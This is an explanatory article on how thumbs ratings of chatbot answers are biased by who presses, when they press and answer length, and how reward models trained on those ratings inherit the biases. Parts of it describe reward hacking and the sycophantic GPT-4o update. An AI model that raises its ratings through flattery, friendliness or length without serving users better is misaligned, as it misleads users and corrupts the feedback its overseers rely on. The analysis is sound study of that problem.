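# Biases in Thumbs-Up and Thumbs-Down Ratings of AI Responses

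## What a thumbs rating records and what companies do with it

Many AI chatbots put optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Each thumbs rating records one person's judgment of one response. Companies collect these ratings in bulk, use them to train new models, and consult them when choosing which model to release. Both uses depend on the assumption that better answers get more thumbs-ups. This is often true, but the exceptions follow patterns that a model trained on the ratings can learn.

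The press rate is the share of responses that receive a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it is low. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a Google coding assistant, users rated about 0.6% of turns. The positivity rate is the share of ratings that are thumbs-ups.

Outsiders rarely see the raw data, so much of the public evidence comes from three papers written with access to it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a model to predict which chatbot messages users would mark with a heart, then trained the chatbot to get more hearts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and reports which user reactions proved usable. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) classifies more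 than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from late 2024 to late 2025.

### What the company stores

When a Claude user gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, according to its help page *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and does not combine it with the same person's other conversations. This protects privacy but makes it harder to tell a discerning rater from someone who gives everything a thumbs-up. OpenAI's users can opt out of having their chats used for training, but if they rate a response, the company may still train on the whole conversation attached to that rating, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

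To train on such records, engineers reduce each one to the conversation so far, the response, and a label of 1 or 0. In the heart-reaction study, Han and colleagues kept up to ten turns of history, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's reply, and the label. The label doesn't record the user's reason, which might be that the code ran, that the tone was kind, or that the whole conversation had gone well and this was its last message. For that reason, Sharma and colleagues treat the Claude ratings as judgments of entire conversations.

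The meaning of 0 also varies. If a data set contains only thumbs ratings, 0 stands for a thumbs-down. In both Meta projects, 0 means that the user didn't give a particular reaction, so a user who hated the answer and a user who liked it and moved on get the same label. Only about 0.1% of messages in Meta's chatbot received a heart, so almost all the zeros were messages with no reaction. Han and colleagues had to raise the share of hearts to 10% of a million training examples to give the model enough to learn from.

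### How annotators' judgements differ

Paid raters are the older source of feedback. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for 404 Media, that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors working on real ChatGPT prompts. A contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of responses, following written guides. Meta's character team had annotators read a conversation and rank alternative replies by how engaging they were. A pairwise preference is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

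Companies use either kind of feedback to train a reward model, which is usually adapted from a language model. It takes a conversation and a response as input and outputs a single number that scores the response. Companies use it in place of human judges because a chatbot produces millions of responses during its training, too many to pay people to score.

For pairwise preferences, Nie and colleagues use a standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

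$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose, $y_r$ is the one the annotator rejected, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score increases relative to the rejected one's.

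The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. If the reward model adds five points to every response in a cheerful conversation, both scores rise by five and the loss stays the same. The model can therefore lower its loss only by using differences between the two answers, not by detecting that the conversation is cheerful or about cooking.

### The thumbs model

A thumbs model is a reward model that predicts whether a response will get a thumbs-up or a similar one-tap reaction. It has no rejected alternative to subtract. Ratings come as unpaired data, meaning single responses from different conversations, and the loss handles each one alone:

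$$L = -\big[\,s \log \sigma(u) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u))\,\big]$$

The label $s$ is 1 if the user gave the reaction and 0 if not, so one of the two terms is always zero. The score $u$ is the number the model outputs after reading the conversation and the response. The function $\sigma$, the same one as before, converts that score into a predicted probability of the reaction, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If $u = 2$, the predicted probability of a thumbs-up is about 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the user gives the thumbs-up and 2.13 if not. Confident mistakes produce a large loss, and over many examples the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often users give the reaction.

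So the thumbs model estimates how likely a user is to press a button. Using anything that helps predict a press lowers the loss, including facts about the conversation that have nothing to do with the answer.

In a hypothetical dataset, 90% of rated role-play messages and 60% of rated debugging answers get a thumbs-up. A reward model can output 0.9 or 0.6 based on the topic alone, and it will predict ratings better than a model that outputs the same score for both, even though neither score depends on the quality of the answer. This would do little harm if the effect of topic stayed separate from the effects of other features, since all candidate replies to one prompt share a topic. But role-play replies also tend to be warm and full of exclamation marks. The reward model may learn to give higher scores to replies with exclamation marks, and would then score a debugging answer higher with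 them than without them.

At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied so much between tasks that their thumbs models could identify the task and use it as a shortcut to predict the score. The models also relied too heavily on signs of satisfaction in earlier turns.

Han and colleagues tried to measure how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. They took a public set of annotators' pairwise preferences, the Anthropic Helpful data, discarded one response from each pair at random, and labelled the other 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two responses than one trained on the full pairs with the pairwise loss, and the gap narrowed as the data grew.

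The experiment shows that a model can learn to rank answers without seeing them side by side, which is reassuring, but its data were simpler than real ratings. A coin flip decided which response to each prompt was kept, so every prompt was equally likely to be labeled 1 or 0, and the topic could not predict the label. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when some conversations attract more thumbs-ups than others.

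The heart model's test score calls for similar caution. On conversations held back from training, the model ranked a message with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. But the two messages generally come from different conversations, and hearts are concentrated in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing. Some unknown part of the 85% could therefore come from recognising the kind of chat.

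### Three uses

The most direct use of ratings is as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and repeated updates make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Companies normally mix several signals, and the weights matter a good deal. Han and colleagues gave annotator-based helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added the heart model at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to compare the results. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs ratings to the GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days in April 2025.

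Ratings can also filter training data. Nie and colleagues use rejection sampling, in which a model writes several replies to a real user's prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best one enters the training set if its score clears a threshold. The chatbot then learns to imitate the selected replies. Nie and colleagues used their thumbs-up model to help rank replies but kept it out of reinforcement learning, where they judged it too open to reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting flaws in the reward model without doing the task better. Filtering is less risky because the reward model can only choose among a few existing replies, whereas reinforcement learning keeps moving the chatbot towards higher scores, including towards replies unlike any that users rated.

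Companies also use thumbs ratings to decide what to release. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different model versions and compares what they do. Meta's character team typically sent 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one, and read the results after a week. Their main measures were how many people engaged and how much. OpenAI says it examines thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in small A/B tests before a launch. Random assignment fixes one problem with unpaired data, since both versions face the same mix of users and topics at the start. If one version then gets more thumbs-ups, the version is very probably the cause, but the test doesn't show whether it got them by being better.

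A thumbs model can also give an early forecast of the results of such a test. Han and colleagues scored ten versions of Meta's chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared the average scores with the change in heart reactions that each version produced among real users. The correlation was 0.95. They conclude that Meta could use the score to block a release that would reduce heart reactions, but only together with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because the score mainly captures positive tone. The correlation is impressive for predicting heart reactions, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and the researchers also found their model poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

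### Why companies want the ratings

Companies collect thumbs ratings partly to save money. Contractors need wages, guides and supervision, while users rate for free for as long as the product runs. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out with eBay, lists scale, context and possibly better representativeness as further advantages over trained annotators. Whether the ratings are more representative depends on which users give them.

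A better argument than cost for using user ratings is that annotators apply the company's guidelines. Han and colleagues object that this optimises for the researchers' idea of a good answer, which users may not share. Annotators also have to guess things that users know. OpenAI's contractors begin by writing down what they believe the person wanted, while the user already knows this and may have tried a suggested recipe or run the code before rating the response.

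Meta also had a commercial reason. Han and colleagues tested whether a person's reactions on their first day with the chatbot correlated with still being active between days 8 and 14. They used logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several factors, and controlled for variables including how many prompts the person sent that day and how often they generated images.

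| First-day ratio, up by 10 percentage points | Odds of staying multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |
| Heart | 1.08 |

Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving. If half of all users stayed, multiplying the odds by 1.05 would raise that share to about 51.2%, multiplying by 1.08 would raise it to 51.9%, and multiplying by 0.93 would lower it to 48.2%. These shifts are small for a large change in behaviour, at least for hearts, because ten points is a hundred times the average rate if the ratio counts hearts per message.

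They are also correlations. Someone who already likes the product will probably press more hearts and come back more often regardless of how good the answers are, and the controls for first-day activity would only partly account for this. Coming back also doesn't show that the answers served the person well. The analysis gives Meta more reason to care about hearts and thumbs as business signals than to treat them as measures of answer quality.

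### What counts as a bias

A bias here is a systematic gap between an answer's chance of getting a thumbs-up and its quality. Quality means how well the answer serves the person who asked, including its accuracy, whether or not they can tell at the time. Slips of the finger and passing whims don't count as biases, because a company can average them out by collecting more ratings. But if users reward some feature of an answer beyond what it contributes to quality, more ratings will strengthen the reward model's tendency to score that feature too highly.

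One kind of answer can get more thumbs-ups than another because users rate it more often or because they rate it more favorably. The share of answers that get a thumbs-up is the share that get rated multiplied by the share of those ratings that are positive. Suppose a chatbot's jokes and tax advice are equally good, and 80% of the ratings on each are positive, but users rate 2% of the jokes and only 1% of the tax answers. Then 1.6% of the jokes and 0.8% of the tax answers get a thumbs-up. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups that counts unrated answers as 0 will score jokes as twice as likely to please users, while a model trained only on rated answers would score the two equally.

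## Who rates, and which answers go unrated

*Reading Between the Lines* describes a Google coding assistant used by 372 developers over nine weeks in spring 2025. They produced about 36,000 turns and rated about 200 of them. These ratings fell in about 120 conversations, 2% of the total, so at most about 120 developers, or a third, rated anything. The ratings were also more clustered than if they had landed on turns at random. Rated conversations had 1.7 ratings on average, whereas most random ratings would have fallen in separate conversations. The data set therefore contains fewer than 200 independent opinions.

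The sample included only people who had made more than ten requests, so it excludes casual users. *Reading Between the Lines* attributes the low press rate to developers not being motivated to interrupt their work. Effort may also help explain why hearts are even rarer in Meta's chatbot. According to Han and colleagues, users have to press and hold a message before they can choose the heart. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because Google's rate includes both thumbs, while Meta's includes only a single positive reaction.

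A company can change how much feedback it gets by changing the product. In an experiment reported in *Feedback by Design* (2026), participants used both ChatGPT and FeedbackGPT, a chatbot with added tools for giving feedback in the conversation. They gave significantly more feedback with FeedbackGPT, but the tools also took more mental effort. The experiment concerned written feedback, so it is only indirect evidence of what a better-placed thumbs button would do.

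### Who says they rate

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, about six months after the product's launch. 76% said they had used the thumbs buttons, and 53% of that group said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. A user who rates one answer every other session, with six answers per session, rates about 8% of answers, which is more than ten times the rate in Google's logs.

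How the researchers recruited respondents probably explains much of the gap. They wanted to study people who had given feedback, so they advertised on forums for active ChatGPT users and screened paid participants with a short questionnaire that asked about submitting feedback. People may also overestimate how often they rate. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that their sample doesn't statistically represent ChatGPT users, or even those who give feedback.

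Among the respondents, daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs buttons, although the association was weak. The researchers found no significant difference by age, gender, region or experience of working in AI. This offers some reassurance that people who rate resemble those who don't, but more than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and the comparison covers only whether people had ever rated, not how often.

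Frequent users contribute many more ratings than occasional users. A daily user who rates one answer every other day supplies about 180 ratings a year, while a monthly user who rates one answer every other session supplies six. If a company pools the ratings, the daily user counts thirty times as much. The company could instead give each person equal weight, unless it removes the link between ratings and user IDs, as Anthropic does.

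Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked people who had never given feedback through ChatGPT's interface for their reason, and 78 answered.

| Reason for not giving feedback | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Unaware of the option | 27 |
| Not enough time or interest | 21 |
| Satisfied, and felt no need | 17 |
| Unsure how to do it | 7 |
| Dissatisfied, but expected no improvement | 1 |
| Other | 5 |

People who don't know about the buttons stay silent whether the answer is good or bad, which lowers the press rate without favoring either thumb. The 17 satisfied people are a bigger problem because they stayed silent when the answers were good, while only one person reported staying silent when dissatisfied. These numbers are small, and people who disliked ChatGPT may have stopped using it and never seen the survey. Still, satisfied users seem to have less reason to press.

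### The selection problem

For an answer to get a thumbs-up, it has to satisfy the user, and the satisfied user then has to press the button. So the chance of a thumbs-up is

$$P(\text{up}) = q \times a$$

where $q$ is the chance that an answer satisfies the user and $a$ is the chance that a satisfied user presses. If dissatisfied users press thumbs-down with chance $b$, and nobody presses the wrong button, then

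$$P(\text{down}) = (1-q) \times b$$

The positivity rate is therefore

$$\text{positivity} = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

This equals $q$ only when $a = b$ (leaving aside the extremes where every answer satisfies or none does). The company sees how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down it received, but it can't see $q$, $a$ or $b$.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 80% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 0.5% of the time, and dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 2% of the time. The 8,000 satisfying answers produce 40 thumbs-ups, and the other 2,000 produce 40 thumbs-downs. The positivity rate is 50%, although 80% of the answers satisfied the user.

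Now suppose the company gives the chatbot a friendlier tone, which makes satisfied users twice as likely to press thumbs-up without satisfying any more of them. The chatbot gets 80 thumbs-ups and 40 thumbs-downs, and its positivity rate rises to 67%. If the company assumed that press rates had stayed the same, it would conclude that satisfaction had risen from 80% to 89%, and so that dissatisfaction had fallen by almost half.

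The positivity rate can even rise while the answers get worse. If the friendlier version satisfied only 75% of users, it would get 75 thumbs-ups and 50 thumbs-downs, for a positivity rate of 60%. An A/B test wouldn't catch this, because the tone changes how readily users rate answers.

Collecting more ratings doesn't help either. With 80 ratings, the margin of error around a 50% positivity rate is about 11 percentage points. With 64,000, it is about 0.4 points, but the estimate is still 50% when the true satisfaction rate is 80%. Very different chatbots can produce exactly the same counts:

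| Satisfied users | Their press rate | Dissatisfied users' press rate | Thumbs-ups | Thumbs-downs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 2% | 40 | 40 |
| 95% | 0.42% | 8% | 40 | 40 |

### Missing not at random

Even if every user formed a verdict on every answer, the company would see only the verdicts that users submitted. What it could infer about the others would depend on why users didn't submit them.

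If users decided at random whether to rate an answer, the submitted verdicts would be a fair sample of all verdicts. Now suppose people asking for recipes rate more often than programmers, but within each topic, rating is unrelated to satisfaction. Recipes would then be overrepresented in the pooled ratings, but the ratings within each topic would still be a fair sample. The company knows the topic of each conversation, so it could correct the overall result. Statisticians call this pattern "missing at random", a slightly confusing name because the chance that a verdict is missing depends on the topic.

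Verdicts are "missing not at random" when the chance that one is missing depends on the verdict itself, even among answers that are alike in everything the company records. In the worked example, 99.5% of the favorable verdicts and 98% of the unfavorable ones are missing, so an unfavorable verdict is four times as likely to reach the company (2% versus 0.5%).

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that chatbot ratings are missing not at random, because people give them when they are delighted or, far more often, when something goes wrong. The paper cites a deployed system whose quality was 34% according to raw feedback and 83% after correction. If the whole gap came from dissatisfied users rating more often than satisfied ones, they would have to rate about 9.5 times as often. But the paper also cites selection factors of more than 28 to 1 between types of interaction,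 so some of the gap may come from which tasks attract feedback. The 83% estimate also depends on the correction method.

The bias could be in the opposite direction in a product where people press thumbs-up to be friendly and leave without rating when disappointed. The mix of raters can also change over time, which Sharma and colleagues list as one possible reason why potentially disempowering conversations became more common in Claude's rated data.

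One way to check thumbs ratings is to compare them with a measure that doesn't require users to press a button. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used an automatic classifier to judge satisfaction from what users wrote next. According to a passage quoted by National Review, requests for information or advice scored higher than requests to produce something, both on the classifier and in direct user feedback. This agreement is encouraging, but it concerns broad categories of request and is little evidence that the two measures would rank two answers to the same question alike. They may also share a bias, since users choose whether to write "thanks" just as they choose whether to press a button.

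### Dropping unrated answers or counting them as 0

A company training a thumbs model can drop the roughly 99% of answers that nobody rated, and the model then learns to predict the positivity rate. If the company labels them 0 instead, as both Meta projects did, the model learns to predict $qa$, the chance that an answer gets a thumbs-up at all.

The two methods reward different changes to the chatbot in the worked example:

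| Change to the chatbot | Positivity rate (unrated dropped) | Thumbs-ups per answer (unrated counted as 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.40% |
| Half of the unsatisfying answers fixed | 69% | 0.45% |
| Every answer satisfies | 100% | 0.50% |
| Satisfied users press twice as often | 67% | 0.80% |
| Dissatisfied users press half as often | 67% | 0.40% |

If the company drops unrated answers, a friendlier tone raises ratings almost as much as fixing half of the chatbot's failures. So does anything that discourages complaints, such as an apology that makes pressing thumbs-down feel rude. The model also gets no examples of the kinds of answers that people never rate, so it must predict their scores from similar answers.

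Counting unrated answers as 0 removes the reward for discouraging complaints, because $b$ doesn't appear in $qa$. But it greatly increases the reward for encouraging thumbs-ups. A chatbot that satisfied everyone would get only 25% more thumbs-ups than the original, while the friendlier tone doubles them. When most answers are already satisfactory, $a$ can increase much more than $q$.

A label of 0 is also poor evidence that an answer failed. Of the 9,960 answers labeled 0 in the original example, 7,960 satisfied the user and only 40 got a thumbs-down. The thumbs model can still learn something from these labels, because good answers get more thumbs-ups than bad ones when satisfied users are equally likely to press thumbs-up after each kind of answer. But it will undervalue any kind of good answer that rarely gets a thumbs-up.

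Han and colleagues found, for example, that their heart model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because users seldom react positively when a chatbot turns them down. They tried filtering such cases out of the training data with a safety classifier, but this reduced the bias only slightly, so they left most of the data alone and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it. Useful clarifying questions may also receive low scores if users save their thumbs-up for the answer that follows.

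Messages that users liked but didn't heart still count as failures after Han and colleagues raise the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% of the training examples. If the company reaches that share by randomly discarding examples without a heart, the odds of a heart rise by a factor of about 111 for every kind of message, so in principle the model still ranks the messages in the same order.

### Weighting ratings by the chance of a press

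A standard correction for uneven response rates is inverse-probability weighting. If users rate one answer in 50, each rating stands in for 50 answers. If they rate one in 250, each rating stands in for 250. The estimated share of satisfied users is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\sum_i s_i/p_i}{\sum_i 1/p_i}$$

where the sums run over the rated answers, $s_i$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and $p_i$ is the chance that the user would rate answer $i$.

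Suppose a chatbot gives 5,000 coding answers, 60% of which satisfy users, and 5,000 recipes, 90% of which do. Users rate 0.4% of the coding answers and 2% of the recipes, and within each topic satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. The coding answers get 12 thumbs-ups and 8 thumbs-downs, and the recipes get 90 and 10. The raw positivity rate is 85%, which is too high because most of the ratings are for recipes. Weighting each rating by the number of answers it represents, 250 for coding and 50 for recipes, gives 7,500 satisfied users out of 10,000, or the correct 75%.

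The method works here because the company can measure the press rate for each topic, and topic fully explains the differences in pressing. It doesn't correct the estimate when pressing depends on satisfaction. In the earlier example, the company sees 80 ratings on 10,000 answers, estimates a press rate of 0.8%, and weights every rating by 125. This turns 40 thumbs-ups and 40 thumbs-downs into 5,000 satisfied and 5,000 dissatisfied users, so the estimated satisfaction rate is still 50%.

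The correct weights are 200 for a thumbs-up and 50 for a thumbs-down, which would give 8,000 satisfied users and 2,000 dissatisfied ones. But to find those weights, the company would need to know how many satisfied users didn't rate, and if it knew that, it would already know the satisfaction rate. It can't get this number from the ratings and would need another source, such as a survey of randomly chosen users that nearly all of them answer.

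*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* uses a related method called post-stratification, which estimates quality within groups of similar interactions and then averages the groups according to their true sizes. In its simplest form, this is the same as weighting each rating by the inverse of its group's press rate. The paper forms the groups by clustering conversations with similar meanings, which can pick up differences that a short list of topics would miss. But a group's estimate will still be too low if the group includes both users whose code worked and users whose code failed, and those whose code failed press more often.

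Smaller groups might separate the failures from the successes, but they contain fewer ratings. At a press rate of 0.6%, a group of 500 answers would have about three ratings. If users rate only one answer in a thousand, each rating represents a thousand answers, and one person's mood can substantially change the estimate. If a group has no ratings, the company cannot use weighting to account for it.

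## Why ratings can favour longer answers

A longer answer may get more thumbs-ups because it contains more of what the user needs, in which case the ratings measure quality correctly. But users may also take length as a sign of effort, and they tend to rate the long answer that finishes a task and leave the short replies that led to it unrated. Training a model on ratings shaped by either habit will make its answers longer without necessarily making them better.

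Longer answers are often more useful. A recipe that gives quantities is longer and better than one that leaves them out. But extra words can also make an answer harder to understand. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that students working with an AI tutor understood less after longer replies, and became confused again more often. They understood more after replies that elaborated concretely, even when the analysis accounted for length. The tutor may have given longer replies to students who were already more confused, so length may not have caused the confusion.

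### Length as a sign of effort

Some of the best evidence that users reward apparent effort comes from *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which concerns how answers appear on screen rather than how long they are. The paper studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models, vote for the better answer, and can also give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In spring 2026, when a model had already answered the same question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it, or replayed a stored one, which appeared almost at once.

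Replayed answers, which appeared all at once, got 62% fewer thumbs-ups and 86% more thumbs-downs than fresh answers, which appeared gradually, from the same model to the same prompt. Differences in wording can't explain the gap, because 265 texts received votes in both forms, and these won 57% of their decisive votes (those that picked a winner) when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the same text superficial or incorrect when it appeared at once.

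This fits the "labor illusion", the finding that people value a service more when they can watch the work happen. But Chen and colleagues point out that text may be easier to follow when it appears gradually, and their data can't separate the two explanations. Answers that took unusually long to arrive for their length were not rated detectably higher. So apparent effort may well change a thumbs rating, but the experiment doesn't show that users interpret length as effort. A longer explanation may also raise a user's trust, and that effect would be hard to distinguish from an impression of effort.

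### Clarifying questions and delayed feedback

At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that users often gave no thumbs-up to early clarifying questions and reacted to the final, concrete answer instead. A missing reaction counted as 0, so a helpful question that nobody rated was treated as a failure. As a result, the models trained on these reactions scored verbose responses higher than clarifying questions.

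Imagine a user who asks a chatbot for a week of dinner plans without mentioning allergies or a budget. The chatbot can ask about them, or it can guess and write out the whole week at once. The rates here are hypothetical:

| Response | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 0.2% |
| Immediate long guess | 1.2% |
| Answer after clarification | 2.0% |

Over 10,000 conversations, the guess gets 120 thumbs-ups and the question gets 20, so a thumbs model that compares them as first replies scores the guess six times as high. If every user replies to the question, the answers that follow get another 200 thumbs-ups, which brings the total to 220. The thumbs model leaves out those 200 because it scores each reply on its own.

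Nie and colleagues' reinforcement learning wouldn't correct this bias, because it takes a fixed conversation history and improves only the next reply. The bias can also affect their ranking of candidate replies. The candidates for the same message may include both a question and a guess, and the thumbs-up score favours the guess.

An A/B test can also produce a wrong comparison. The clarifying chatbot gets 220 thumbs-ups from 20,000 responses, a rate of 1.1% per response, while the guessing chatbot gets 1.2%. A company would release the guessing chatbot if it counted thumbs-ups per response, but the clarifying chatbot if it counted them per conversation, where the rates are 1.2% for the guessing chatbot and 2.2% for the clarifying one.

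Asking a question isn't always better, though, because some users will leave rather than answer. If only half of users reply, the two approaches get the same number of thumbs-ups.

Dropping unrated responses could remove the penalty on questions. If users gave a thumbs-down to 0.05% of questions and 0.8% of guesses, the positivity rate would be 80% for questions and 60% for guesses. But only 25 of the 10,000 questions would have a rating for the model to learn from. A company could instead credit each question with any thumbs-up on the next answer, which would raise the score for questions from 0.2% to 2.2%. However, a pointless question would get the same credit whenever a good answer followed it.

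Han and colleagues found a related pattern when they trained Meta's chatbot to get more hearts. The trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question, such as "How can I help you further?", about half as often as the original. In one example, where a user said they were unhappy, the heart model scored a reply that offered a list of resources higher than one that ended by asking what was on the user's mind. Most of these questions invite more conversation rather than clarify a request, and Han and colleagues link their decline to users' habit of giving hearts at the end of a chat. The result supports the idea that reactions can discourage questions, but not that users were waiting for a longer answer.

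### How much length moves votes

Many of the published measurements of length bias come from pairwise votes, which show whether people tend to prefer the longer of two answers. Voters judge both answers, so short replies don't go unrated, as they can with thumbs ratings.

Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, drew early attention to the link between length and reward in models trained on human preferences. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, then addressed length bias in AlpacaEval, a test judged by a language model. They fitted a statistical model to predict the judge's choices from the length difference and other features, and used it to estimate what the judge would choose if both answers were equally long. This adjustment raised the test's correlation with human votes on the public site Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the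 AI judge had favoured length more than people did.

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, introduced a similar adjustment for its human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length and formatting to the regression that ranks the models. With length alone, the regression is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z), \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

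where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their answers in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and $\gamma$ measures how much length moves the vote. Dividing by the total length makes a gap of 20 tokens count for more between short answers. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, $z$ is 0.33, while for 520 and 500 it is 0.02. Before fitting, the analysts rescale $z$ so that one unit is a standard deviation, a typical spread between two answers.

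Li and colleagues found that length mattered far more than any kind of formatting. After they adjusted the rankings for both, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

Two projects have repeated the measurement. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model and asked people to vote on the results in two rounds. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes on French-language conversations from compar:IA. All the estimates below account for which models were competing and how they formatted their answers.

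| Votes | Change in odds of winning per standard deviation of extra length | 95% interval | Chance of winning an otherwise even vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, 2024 | +28% | not given | 56% |
| Huang and colleagues, first round | +18% | −4% to +45% | 54% |
| Huang and colleagues, second round | +48% | +27% to +75% | 60% |
| Zilinskas and colleagues | +8.3% | +5.7% to +10.6% | 52% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the size of a standard deviation differs between data sets and Zilinskas and colleagues also control for vocabulary and sentence structure, which overlap with length. Length still matters, but its estimated effect varies a good deal.

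The effect of length looks much larger in the raw figures, but much of it may reflect better chatbots writing more. In the first round run by Huang and colleagues, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were of similar length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. However, the weakest chatbots often gave very short answers, and once the analysis accounts for model and formatting, the interval for the effect of length in that round includes zero.

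Before the second round, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to train it. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from a median of 61 tokens per answer to 508, and its score rose more than any other chatbot's, even after adjustment for length and formatting. This would be expected if its short answers had been leaving things out. The chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra went from a median of 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with the best.

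Zilinskas and colleagues found a similar limit to the benefit of length. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. Extra words may fill gaps in a short answer but add little to one that is already complete. Voters may also stop noticing differences in length once both answers are long.

Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, warn that longer, more confident answers may win even when their information is no better. They add that this effect is hard to separate from what users actually want, and that some voters may judge by length or formatting without reading both answers carefully.

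Ratings of single answers are closer to thumbs ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had scored from 1 to 100, usually after seeing several answers to the same prompt. Scores were associated at least as strongly with features such as length, formatting and refusal wording as with text measures of qualities such as factuality and creativity, whose importance people had rated beforehand. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their scores, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. A model trained on everyone's ratings would learn an average preference for length that suits neither group.

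In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), messages that users rated 4 or 5 averaged 2,123 characters, compared with 1,275 for those rated 1 or 2. Yet the correlation between length and rating was only 0.07. This can happen if low ratings are rare, because a few short, low-rated messages barely affect a correlation across all messages.

### When the effect is small

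Some studies find almost no preference for length. In *SocialArena* (2026), which compares role-playing chatbots, the winning reply was the longer one in only 51.05% of comparisons. Length may have had less influence there because the replies were short and annotators had to justify each choice. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the answers people chose averaged 956 characters, compared with 940 for the ones they rejected.

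The heart-reaction study is the most relevant counterexample because Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on real users' reactions. They found a correlation of only 0.10 between length and the heart model's score, so length accounted for about 1% of the variation in scores. Answers were 1% longer than the original chatbot's when training put moderate weight on hearts, and 2% shorter when it put the most weight on them. If training had raised the score by lengthening answers, they should have grown longer as the weight on hearts increased.

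This shows that training on user reactions doesn't inevitably lengthen answers. But Han and colleagues made sure the correlation was small before they trained the chatbot, and answers might have grown longer if they hadn't. Users also give hearts mainly for warmth, which a short message can convey, whereas a thumbs-up for a finished task will often go to a long answer.

Nor does a low overall correlation rule out a strong preference for length in some conversations. Suppose a chatbot sends equal numbers of three kinds of message:

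| Message | Length | Chance of a reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 20 tokens | 0.5% |
| Brief answer to a question | 160 tokens | 0.1% |
| Long answer to a question | 300 tokens | 0.5% |

The correlation between length and the chance of a reaction is exactly zero because short goodbyes and long answers both often get reactions. But a model trained on these reactions would score a long answer to a question five times as high as a brief one. A company would detect this preference for length only if it measured the correlation separately for each kind of conversation, or among different replies to the same prompt.

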